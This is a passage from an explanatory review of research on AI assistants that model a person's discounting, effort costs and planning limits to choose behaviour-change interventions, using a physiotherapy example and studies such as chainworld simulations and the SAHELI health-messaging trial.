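The assistant also has to try different actions, because an app that has never awarded a badge has no evidence of what badges do for this patient. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, the assistant chose at random 10 per cent of the time. With a real person, the assistant will therefore send some messages only to learn their effect.

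An assistant learns faster with a small model because it can infer more from each observation. On a five-step chain, a general model-based learner that treats every combination of progress, last action and intervention separately has to observe each of 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 situations to learn what happens there. The chainworld has twelve unknown numbers, and the assistant can learn about several of them from one observation. If the patient exercises unaided three steps from the goal, the assistant can infer that they will also do so at two steps and at one, while the general learner can infer nothing about those steps. A model-free learner is slower still, because it has to work out the value of an early session from a reward that comes only at the end.

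Nofshin (2024) points out in *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* that learning methods in robotics need thousands of interactions, and no single user of an app will provide that many.

Gazi and colleagues describe the choice of model as a trade-off between bias and variance. A simple model has bias, meaning it is wrong in a consistent way, while a complex model has variance, meaning its estimates change sharply with every new observation. When data are scarce, variance often does more harm, so designers deliberately choose models they know are too simple. This is also risky. In one case the survey describes, a learner with a wrong model settled on different behaviour each time it ran in the same environment.

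Pooling data from many users also reduces variance, but it risks treating everyone as average. In Nofshin and colleagues' experiments, the chainworld assistant learned about each person from scratch. It might learn even faster if it started with estimates based on earlier patients.

### The test on simulated people

Nofshin and colleagues ran 200 trials of 15 episodes each to test how quickly the assistant learns. Each trial had a new simulated person, and an episode ended when that person reached the goal or quit. Each person was a chainworld planner with a randomly drawn discount factor γ between 0.01 and 0.99, a burden between −1 and −0.2 and a goal worth between 5 and 15. Exercise always brought progress. The interventions raised γ by 0.3 or cut the burden by 0.4 for everyone, but the assistant had to learn this. It drew its candidates from ranges that included all the true values.

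The comparison included an oracle assistant that knew every parameter from the start. The others were a model-free learner, a general model-based learner, an assistant that acted at random, one that always acted on γ and one that always acted on the burden.

The chainworld assistant matched the oracle's performance in fewer episodes than any of the other learning assistants. The model-free learner needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random, so it was no help in a 15-episode trial. Nofshin and colleagues then put their simulated people in two-dimensional grids of 18, 40 and 70 states that reduce exactly to a chainworld. The chainworld assistant again learned fastest, because its number of unknowns doesn't grow with the grid. Even after 15 episodes, the general model-based learner did no better than random and worse than the assistants that always made the same intervention.

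An assistant with the right model unsurprisingly beats assistants with no model, but the advantage is large. With the right model, 15 episodes are enough, while even 100 may not be enough without one. This supports using *some* small model of the person, but it doesn't show whether the chainworld is the right one.

The reported results cover only the simulated people whom the oracle could get to the goal. According to Nofshin and colleagues, this restriction reduces noise and doesn't change the ranking of the methods. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a real app can't screen its users this way. Some of them won't reach the goal whatever messages it sends, so the reported averages overstate what the app would achieve across all its users.

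The physical therapy example also has a problem with episodes. The assistant learns across 15 of them, and a simulated person who quits in one returns for the next, but a real patient who abandons therapy may not come back. Repeated episodes better suit the flashcard app that Nofshin planned to test. Success there means completing a target number of study sessions each week, and a student who misses the target can try again the following Monday.

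Moore and colleagues' simulations included an assistant that intervened every time without learning about the person. It never missed a person who needed help, but its rate of needless interventions was 0.8, and these interventions kept its total reward low.

### Habituation and learning

People get used to repeated messages, an effect known as habituation. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that it is well documented in digital interventions but leave it out of their model. Three steps from the goal, patient A needs a γ of about 0.65 to keep going. A vivid exercise in imagination that raises γ from 0.5 to 0.7 is enough, but if repetition halves its effect, γ rises only to 0.6, which is too low.

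Habituation could make the plan fail for a patient who needs help at twenty sessions in a row, though it hardly matters for one who needs a single message. The three-window policy intervenes at every step in the middle window, whereas an assistant that allowed for habituation might alternate between badges and imagination, or save its strongest message for a bad day. It would also need to estimate how receptive the patient still is, which it can't observe. That would make its problem a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve.

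The chainworld patient also never learns. Real patients may find that the exercises hurt less with practice, in which case the assistant should gradually withdraw. They may also notice that they get badges on days when they hesitate, and start to hesitate more. A chainworld assistant cannot represent either change because it assumes the person's parameters return to the same values after every intervention.

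Other researchers have used learning to change behaviour. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that an approach based on quantitative models of learning shaped people's choices most successfully in its task. A planner that uses learning in this way can aim for effects that outlast the intervention, which may matter most for a patient who will one day stop using the app.

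## Can an assistant tell from behaviour which parameter is at fault?

Often it can't, because patients with different faults can behave exactly the same. Patient B is like patient A except that B's discount factor γ is 0.9 rather than 0.5, and B's burden is −3 rather than −1. So patient B cares more about the future than patient A but finds the exercises much more unpleasant.

| Steps left | A: pursuing | A: quitting | B: pursuing | B: quitting |
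|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.84 | 0.9 |

Patients A and B both keep going when they are two steps from the goal and quit when they are three steps away, but they need different help. At three steps, raising γ to 0.7 is enough to keep patient A going. For patient B, even raising γ to 0.99 fails, because pursuing the goal is then worth 0.79 and quitting is worth 0.99. Cutting patient B's burden by 0.7 works, because pursuing the goal is then worth 1.06 and quitting is worth 0.9.

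Many other patients would behave like these two. The next table gives the size of burden that produces the same behaviour for each of several values of γ.

| γ | Size of burden |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 to 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 to 2.47 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 to 3.79 |

Every γ above 0.1 fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable burden. The assistant can therefore use the point where a patient gives up to infer how γ and the burden are related, but it learns hardly anything about either alone.

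The patients' mistakes contain more information. If both choose with a noise level of 0.2, patient A skips about 8 per cent of sessions when two steps from the goal, and patient B skips fewer than one in a thousand. But this only helps an assistant that knows the noise level. If patient B's choices were three times as noisy, both patients would skip about 8 per cent of the time. The assistant would then have to compare how often they exercise when three steps from the goal, which is 0.7 per cent for patient A and 5 per cent for patient B. Measuring such small percentages takes hundreds of observations at a point where the patient usually quits.

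The assistant could also test this by sending a message that raises γ. Patient A would then exercise and patient B would not. But if the patient skips the session, the message may have been too weak, and the test may have made the patient disengage.

### Behaviour maps

Ankile and colleagues draw this kind of ambiguity as a *behaviour map*. The horizontal axis is γ, and the vertical axis is confidence, p, the probability the person assigns to an action having its intended result. For each pair of values, they solve the person's decision problem and colour the point by the resulting behaviour. Each coloured region is a "user type", a set of traits that all lead to the same behaviour. They define behaviours coarsely, so skipping every Monday and skipping every Tuesday can count as the same behaviour.

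They describe three simple worlds, each with two possible behaviours:

- In the **Big-Small world**, the person chooses between a small reward nearby and a big one far away, such as a free afternoon or a healed ankle. The boundary on the map runs from top to bottom, with short-sighted people on one side and far-sighted people on the other.
- In the **Cliff world**, the person can take a short path along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An intense exercise programme is like the short path, because it could speed up recovery but could also cause another injury. The boundary cuts off the corner of the map where people are far-sighted and unconfident.
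- In the **Wall world**, the person can pay to go straight through a wall or walk around it for free. In-person therapy, for example, costs more than virtual therapy but is better targeted. Behaviour changes twice as γ rises.

The Wall world is the least intuitive. Suppose the goal is worth 10, crossing the wall carries an immediate penalty of 1, and the goal is two steps away through the wall or six steps away around it. With γ = 0.1, the goal is worth almost nothing by either route, so the person avoids the penalty and walks around. With γ = 0.5, going through is worth 1.5 and going around 0.16, so the person goes through. With γ = 0.99, the delay hardly matters, and the person walks around again because that is worth 9.4, compared with 8.8 for going through. An assistant that sees someone walk around the wall therefore can't tell whether they are extremely short-sighted or extremely patient.

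So what an assistant can infer depends on the task. In the Big-Small world, it can tell low from high γ but can learn little about confidence. In the Cliff world, it can learn something about both traits from the behaviour of a person in the cut-off corner, but anyone else could have almost any combination of them.

Ankile and colleagues also use the maps to choose a first intervention for a new user. If behaviour varies mostly along the γ axis, an intervention on γ is more likely to change what the person does. They treat two worlds as equivalent if they have the same number of behaviours and stretching the boundaries of one map can produce those of the other. A chain of exercise sessions with a way to quit is equivalent to the Big-Small world. If dieting is also equivalent to it, a designer can start with γ for both exercise and dieting. Because stretching moves the boundaries, the equivalence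 does not show how large a change the person needs.

The maps make inference look easier than it is because they hold the rewards fixed. Patients A and B differ in their burden, which is not on either axis. On a map of γ against burden, they would lie in the same region, and the boundary between "low" and "high" γ would move with the burden. Nofshin acknowledges the general problem that, in a single environment, a short-sighted person and a person who sees little reward in the goal both avoid it, so the data can't separate them.

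### Separating wants from planning faults

So far, the patient has been a perfect planner with one or two unknown parameters. An assistant that doesn't know how the patient plans is much less able to tell which parameter is at fault.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. They assume the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must find the pair (p, R) that produced this behaviour.

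"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. A patient who skips exercises could therefore want anything. Watching the patient in more environments may not help either, because the planner can treat each environment differently.

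Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that it picks out the wrong ones. These three are all about as short as an explanation can be:

- The patient wants nothing, and their planner outputs the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.
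- The patient wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The patient wants, at each moment, to do anything else, and always picks the worst option.

Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. These three explanations are barely longer than that description. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function, need only short programs.

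If we reverse the reward function in any explanation of the patient and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a patient who wants a healed shoulder and plans fairly well from one who wants a stiff shoulder and is terrible at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept as sensible is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to encode, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. The argument is plausible, but the example of the reversed patient is enough to make the case against simplicity without it.

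People judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these from observation alone. BMRL also makes normative assumptions, since it assumes that the patient plans perfectly and wants the shoulder healed. When its assistant concludes that γ is too low, it relies partly on the skipped sessions and partly on these assumptions, which no number of skipped sessions can test.

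### Learning how people plan

Perhaps weaker assumptions would be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. A neural network learns to imitate the person's planning there, and the observer then uses it to work out what the person wants in the other tasks.
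- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusts its planning and its guesses about rewards together to fit the person.

They tested both methods on simulated people moving around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some of the people planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, or changed their minds as a reward came closer. Each type also had a noisy version. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

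| What the method assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The person's wants are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal | 86.4% |

Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one. When the researchers removed the last method's initial training on a perfect planner, its score fell to 2.6 per cent, as one would expect if nothing rules out the reversed patient.

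All four methods used a neural network to imitate planning, which lowered their scores. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent and a learned planner about 87 per cent. The exact algorithm also scored 96 per cent on people who changed their minds as rewards came closer, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal, but only 9 per cent on people who were optimal apart from random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that assistants need a middle way between learning everything and assuming a particular bias.

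The amount of data is the greater obstacle for a phone app. These methods used 8,000 complete policies, and the first method needed 7,000 from tasks where the observer already knew the rewards. No single user of an app provides that much data, and pooling data from many users would mean assuming that they all plan alike, whereas the aim is to learn how one patient plans.

### When the discounting is known but the rewards are not

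Even if the assistant knows exactly how the patient plans and discounts, and has unlimited data, the patient's behaviour may not reveal enough about the rewards to predict what the patient would do with a different discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025) proved a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Skalse and Abate focus mainly on people who do not discount at a constant rate, and so can change their minds as time passes. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan looks worthwhile because its value is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.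 Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of planner. A *resolute* planner sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* planner buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and never buys it.

The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and that the observer knows both the environment and the discounting. They also assume that the person chooses better actions more often and makes fewer errors as the difference in value between actions grows. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated planners determines their rewards, except for changes that raise or lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Such changes don't affect behaviour because they leave the differences in value between those actions the same.

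Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour can produce different behaviour once the discounting changes. The broadest theorem covers all three kinds of planner and almost any environment, requiring only that the person's actions affect where they end up. If two ways of discounting treat a one-step delay differently, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first and different behaviour under the second.

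Although the paper is about changing minds, this theorem also covers a change from one constant rate to another, which is what an intervention on γ is. A hypothetical twin of patient A enjoys the session three steps from the goal, so it feels like +1 instead of −1. The next day the twin is sore, which feels like −4 whether or not they exercise that day. With γ = 0.5, the extra enjoyment of 2 and the discounted soreness of 2 cancel out, so the twin behaves exactly like patient A in every state and makes mistakes equally often. If the assistant raises γ to 0.7, the soreness counts for 2.8. Pursuing the goal is then worth 0.44 to the twin and quitting 0.7, so the twin still quits, while patient A would go on.

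The chainworld excludes this twin because it makes the burden the same at every session. This rigidity is useful because it lets the assistant predict the effect of a message it has never sent. But the prediction depends on the burden being constant, which data from before the message could not have confirmed.

### Better evidence

An assistant can learn more by observing the person in situations where the candidate explanations predict different choices. Two small offers would distinguish patient A from patient B. The first is a choice between a reward worth 1 tomorrow and one worth 2 in four days, with no effort required, so the burden doesn't affect the decision. Patient A values these at 0.5 and 0.125 and takes the earlier one, while patient B values them at 0.9 and 1.31 and waits. The second offer is an immediate reward worth 2 for one extra session that brings no progress. Because nothing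 is delayed, γ plays no role, and patient A accepts because the session feels like −1, while patient B refuses because it feels like −3.

Finding such situations in a complicated task is a search problem. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that generates environments in which a person's behaviour should be especially informative about their rewards. They report that it finds these environments efficiently and improves reward learning. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the learner repeatedly chooses an environment, watches what the person does there, updates its probabilities for the possible reward functions, and uses these to choose the next environment.

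Varying the environment also guards against learning rewards that stop working when the environment changes. According to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this can happen to rewards learned in a single environment after slight changes in how it responds to actions, even if data are abundant. For example, an assistant that has only seen a patient exercise at home may predict badly once the patient moves to a gym.

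A physiotherapist can't vary a patient's situation as freely as a game designer can rearrange a maze. The therapist could change the length or difficulty of sessions within medical limits. For situations the therapist can't create, the obvious substitute is a questionnaire that describes them and asks what the patient would choose. Psychologists measure discounting in much this way, with choices between smaller amounts of money soon and larger amounts later, and there are established questionnaires on patients' confidence in doing their exercises.

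Both remedies assume that the person has the same parameters in the test as in the task. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Zhang and Ma found a weak correlation between discounting money and putting off coursework, which suggests that a money questionnaire would be a poor guide to one patient's γ for shoulder exercises. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even trivial changes, such as reordering the questions, can change people's judgements of their own values.

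How someone reaches a decision can also be evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game, either because she wants the money or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing. If she decided by estimating the odds from the cards, that suggests she wants the money. If she called because Bob seemed confident, she probably expected him to win, which fits wanting to flatter him. An app might similarly check whether a patient opens the progress chart before deciding to skip, but it would still rely on an assumption about what looking at the chart means.

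### Recovering a memory limit

Inference from behaviour alone can work well if the assumptions are strong enough. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies a person who makes mistakes because they forget. The simulated user has to find an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, remember what it was, and walk to the matching object at the end of one of the two arms. The reward for choosing the correct arm shrinks with every step taken, and there is no reward for choosing the wrong one.

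At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being replaced by a blank. The user works out what to believe from whatever memories are left, and then acts almost optimally on that belief. They also plan with their own forgetfulness in mind, so different values of θ lead to recognisably different behaviour:

- With θ = 0, the user looks once and walks straight to the correct arm.
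- With θ = 0.4, the user stays to look several times before leaving.
- With θ = 0.7, the user forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, looking is pointless, so the user goes straight to one of the arms at random.

To infer θ, the assistant keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, a set of memories the user might have. After every step, it updates each memory using the candidate's rate of forgetting, then works out what the user would believe and how likely they would have been to take that step. It gives more weight to candidates that made the step likely and less to the others. This method, a *nested particle filter*, is quick enough to run while the user is still walking.

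Zhu and colleagues tested the assistant on users with θ between 0 and 1, in increments of 0.1. The error in its estimate of θ had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78. By step 100 the error averaged less than 0.01. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run, the assistant for a while rated 0.6 about as plausible as the true value of 0.4, because users with these two values often act alike. When users acted more randomly, the assistant learned more slowly and its final error was larger.

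An assistant then used these estimates to choose between doing nothing, reminding the user of something they had seen, and telling them which way to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and direct advice a larger one. The simulated user always believed reminders but took advice only when unsure what to do. The assistant learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. From 0.4 to 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some direct advice, often just before the turn into an arm. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct advice, since the user would have forgotten a reminder almost at once.

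This is the strongest case here for diagnosing the fault, because the diagnosis changes the kind of help and the assistant can make it within minutes. But the assistant started with the layout of the maze, how the user's actions worked in it, what the user wanted, and the fact that the user's only weakness was memory. It also had the exact form of the forgetting and a ready-made policy for each of the eleven possible values of θ, so it only had to infer θ. The simulated users also followed the model exactly, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. If patient B were in the maze and turned back because walking was unpleasant, this assistant could only attribute that to a bad memory.

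### Planning too briefly

The assistant could also misjudge the patient with γ = 0.9 and a burden of only −1 who looks two sessions ahead. This patient exercises when two steps from the goal but quits when three steps away, because the healed shoulder is then too far ahead to be considered. Patients A and B behave the same way, but neither intervention helps this patient. Raising γ to 0.99 slightly lowers the total value of the two sessions the patient considers, and cutting the burden by 0.7 leaves the value of pursuit at −0.57, compared with 0.9 for quitting.

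In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both how long a person plans and what the person wants. They assume the person uses a planning method that gives a usable answer whenever it stops and a better one if it continues. The stopping point is the person's *inference budget*. To find it, they run the method once up to the longest budget and record its answer at every stage, so testing all the budgets takes no longer than testing the longest. They then look for the budgets and rewards that best fit the person's choices.

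In their example, a person in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the way to the orange one is complicated. A limited search explains both choices, which no fixed preference does. This person might need only a hint about the first turn. In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggested that an assistant could step in when it expects a mistake, or adapt to the weaknesses of the people it works with.

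In maze simulations, the method correctly predicted 44 per cent of the simulated people's next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a model that treats mistakes as random. It also recovered their budgets almost perfectly. However, the simulated people planned exactly as the method assumes, so this was a test under ideal conditions.

With real people, the advantage nearly disappeared. In chess, with players grouped by strength, the inference-budget model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves and the best rival model predicted 43.77 per cent. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the inference-budget model was 0.1 points better than the random-error model with players grouped by skill, and 0.8 points worse with rounds grouped by difficulty. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, which is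 some evidence that they measure planning. But because the models predicted almost equally well, the moves themselves give little reason to prefer one explanation of the mistakes over the other.

An app with a few weeks of skipped sessions has far less data than the millions of chess moves Jacob and colleagues worked with. Its assistant may do better to choose help that works under several explanations than to look for the right one. Cutting the burden by 0.7 gets both patient A and patient B past the third step from the goal, so the assistant doesn't need to know which of them it is helping. It should still consider the possibility that the patient looks only two sessions ahead and needs a calendar of the whole course instead of a badge.

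## Which errors in the model of the person are harmless?

An assistant that mistakes patient A for patient B can still choose the right intervention. Nofshin and colleagues accept that real people are more complicated than a chainworld. They ask which people would still get the best interventions from an assistant that plans with one.

### AI equivalence

Nofshin and colleagues call two models of a person *AI equivalent* if both lead the assistant to the same best policy. One model usually has more states than the other, so the definition includes a translation. The function f turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and gₛ does the same for the person's actions in state s. The models are equivalent if

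π∗(s, a) = π̂∗(f(s), gₛ(a))

for every state s and every previous action a. The left side is the assistant's best intervention for a person who follows the detailed model. The right side is its best intervention for a person who follows the simple one.

The two models don't have to predict the same behaviour. Suppose patient C has patient A's parameters and a course of four sessions, but the first session is a novelty and feels like +1 instead of −1. On the first day, patient C expects to quit the day after, so exercising is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Quitting at once is worth 0.5, so patient C goes to the session.

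| Steps left | Patient A | Patient C | Best action for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Quits, with or without a message | Exercises unaided | Nothing |
| 3 | Quits unless helped | Quits unless helped | Either intervention |
| 2 | Exercises unaided | Exercises unaided | Nothing |
| 1 | Exercises unaided | Exercises unaided | Nothing |

An assistant that used patient A's model for patient C would send the right message on the right day, even though it expected patient C to have quit by then. Patients can differ even more and still be equivalent under the definition. For example, a patient who would always finish alone is equivalent to one whom no message can help, because the best policy for both is to send no messages.

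Nofshin and colleagues also want behavioural scientists to learn from the model's parameters why a person gives up. AI equivalence doesn't support that use, because a chain can produce all the right interventions with the wrong parameters.

Older notions of equivalence are stricter. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines an *MDP homomorphism* as a translation that preserves every reward and every probability of moving between groups of states. *Bisimulation* requires the same but leaves the actions unchanged. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains that, because of this strictness, a homomorphism also preserves the value of the best policy. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proposes a looser notion that covers every homomorphism and bisimulation, as well as some other pairs of models.

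Comparing only the best actions can be risky. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman rank five ways of treating different states as one, from preserving the whole one-step model to preserving only the best action. When only the best action is preserved, planning on the merged states can produce a plan that is suboptimal for the original problem. AI equivalence rules this out by definition, because planning with the simple model has to give the right interventions, but the definition doesn't include a way to find such a model.

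*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) shows why a looser standard of accuracy allows simpler models. Two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same results in the Bellman equation for a chosen set of policies and value functions. As that set grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect description of it is left. In BMRL, the model of the person only has to be accurate enough to identify which of three actions the assistant should take, so many imperfect models will do.

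### Which people a chain can stand in for

If the best policy for a person has the three-window shape (silence, then help, then silence), some chainworld leads to the same policy, however complicated the person is (Nofshin and colleagues, Theorem 5.5).

The proof constructs a chain in which exercise always works, skipping never leads to relapse or quitting, and quitting has no reward. The designer then chooses the burden, the goal's value and γ to put the person's unaided threshold in the right place. For example, with γ = 0.5 and a burden of −1, any goal worth between 6 and 14 makes this person stop three steps away. The strength of each intervention sets the threshold with help.

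The proof has a small gap. The probability that a person who skips will quit also affects whether helping is worthwhile for the assistant, and the constructed chain sets this probability to zero. A designer could probably close the gap by raising it, since a person who gains nothing from quitting plans the same way whatever the probability is.

The theorem makes some of the chainworld's inaccuracies about people look less serious. No chainworld patient loses motivation halfway and then recovers it, or starts without help and later stops. But if a real patient does either and needs help during only one unbroken stretch, some chain still gives the assistant the right policy. A student who struggles in weeks two and six of an online course but copes well in between needs help in two separate stretches, and no chain can produce that policy.

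Nofshin and colleagues describe four kinds of people whom a chain can represent.

In a *monotonic chainworld*, the parameters can change along the way, as long as the value of pursuing the goal relative to quitting never falls as the goal gets closer. For example, a student might be less likely to drop out after a lazy day in the last week of a course than in the first. This student still has a single threshold under each intervention, so the three-window proof applies unchanged.

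In *progress worlds*, several measures of progress reduce to one distance from the goal. If a patient needs three more steps of strength and two of flexibility, in any order, the assistant can count five steps left and ignore how they divide. This requires that any two positions equally far from the goal also be equally far from quitting. The condition fails for a nearly healed patient whose insurance is about to run out, because that patient is closer to quitting than an equally healed patient whose insurance will last.

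*Multi-chain worlds* have several routes to dropping out. If a skipped day carries a 10 per cent chance of quitting from boredom and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing the lift to the clinic, a single chain can use one combined chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5 per cent. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent when any one cause ends the therapy at once. They assume that exercising carries no risk of dropping out, so the proof doesn't cover a patient who gets injured during a session. They also prove equivalence for a case in which fatigue builds up and the patient can take rest days, but they assume that the result of every action is certain and that a rest day feels as unpleasant as a session. They have no proof for cases where several reasons for quitting build up slowly together, such as growing pain and fading interest.

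In a *negative effect world*, the interventions backfire. A badge might strike a retired surgeon as childish and make the exercises more of a chore. The best policy is then to award no badges, just as it is for someone on whom badges have no effect. This error is harmless only once the assistant has learned about it. Until then it has to try badges, and every attempt makes the surgeon more likely to skip the exercises. AI equivalence doesn't account for this harm because it is a comparison of the best policies, not of what it takes to learn them.

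The proofs for progress worlds and multi-chain worlds work by matching all the rewards and probabilities to those of a chain, so the stricter definition of a homomorphism would have been enough. Only the monotonic and negative effect worlds need the looser definition.

### Finding the right chain

Theorem 5.5 guarantees that a suitable chain exists, but the assistant keeps whichever candidate makes the person's record most probable. This candidate may lead to the wrong interventions.

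That would happen with patient C, who exercises unaided on the first day. With a noise level of 0.2, a candidate with patient A's parameters would exercise unaided about once in 500 times, while a far-sighted candidate with γ = 0.9 would almost certainly do so. The assistant therefore adopts the far-sighted candidate, for whom the best policy is to send no messages. The next day patient C gets no message and quits. Patient A's parameters now fit the record better, because the far-sighted candidate would hardly ever have skipped, but the assistant can no longer help unless patient C comes back.

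Designers usually train a model to predict well in the hope that it will also lead to good decisions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that the two do not always go together, and named this problem objective mismatch. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the remedies, which now form several related families of methods, in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

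A trial in India measured the difference in real people. ARMMAN, a non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening, and ARMMAN's health workers can phone only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that chooses whom to call. It models each mother as an MDP with two states, defined by whether she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. Four probabilities describe how she moves between the states with and without a call.

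The trial divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group got no calls. In each of the other two, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, using the same kind of model. The researchers trained one model to predict the women's listening and the other to choose calls that would keep women listening. They measured how far listening fell below its starting level, added up over the weeks. Compared with the group that got no calls, this loss was 10 per cent smaller with the model trained to predict and 31 per cent smaller with the model trained to choose calls.

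*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), which introduced the training method, had already found that the model with the smallest prediction error led to worse decisions. The difference in decision quality was larger when there was less data, and an app has very little data on someone who has used it for two weeks. A chainworld assistant could use the same method by preferring candidate models whose interventions would have worked well in past records. It would need records from many earlier patients, since one person's record is too short to show which interventions would have worked well.

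SAHELI's model is even cruder than a chainworld, and it still helped. This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful with a crude model of a person. It is weaker evidence for the chainworld, because SAHELI's model has no discount factor or burden and does not explain why a mother stops listening.

### Simulated people who break the assumptions

Where Nofshin and colleagues had no proof of equivalence, they ran simulations in which the person broke one of the chainworld's assumptions. Each test compared the chainworld assistant with the best of its five earlier rivals, excluding the oracle, which knows the person's parameters from the start. The table gives the average reward in the sixth of 15 episodes. Because the assistant loses 50 when a person quits, a low average mostly means that many people quit.

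| What breaks the assumption | Low: chainworld | Low: best rival | High: chainworld | High: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden varies | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Value of the goal varies | −5.53 | −14.76 | −6.90 | −14.66 |
| Pain of losing progress varies | −5.97 | −14.78 | −11.01 | −15.43 |
| Reward for quitting varies | −8.08 | −15.18 | −13.38 | −14.63 |
| Chance of quitting varies | −5.03 | −14.78 | −6.41 | −12.13 |
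| Chance of quitting at the start varies | −5.80 | −14.81 | −5.83 | −14.36 |
| Chance of losing progress varies | −5.05 | −14.78 | −5.19 | −13.38 |
| Chance that exercise works varies | −5.82 | −15.24 | −19.38 | −17.85 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.70 | −21.19 |
| Person chooses imperfectly | −7.23 | −16.01 | −24.27 | −23.39 |
| Wrong distance to quitting | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |
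| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |

In the first nine tests, one parameter changed at random at every step, as it might with a person's mood. At the low level, a reward could differ from the person's average by up to 0.5, and a probability or γ by up to 0.1. At the high level, the limits were 2.5 for rewards and 0.5 for probabilities and γ.

Nofshin and colleagues write that their assistant beat the rivals in nine of the twelve tests at the low level, but their table shows ten wins, all with margins of error that don't overlap. The assistant practically tied in the burden test and lost only when the distance to the goal was wrong.

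At the high level, the chainworld assistant was ahead in seven tests, but its lead exceeded the margins of error in only three: those that varied the value of the goal, the chance of losing progress and the chance of quitting at the start. It clearly lost one test, again the one with the wrong distance to the goal.

The discount factor, γ, is a typical example. The assistant did about twice as well as the best alternative when the person's γ varied by up to 0.1, but this lead disappeared when γ varied by up to 0.5. With variation that large, a person whose average γ is 0.5 could be extremely short-sighted one day and extremely far-sighted the next.

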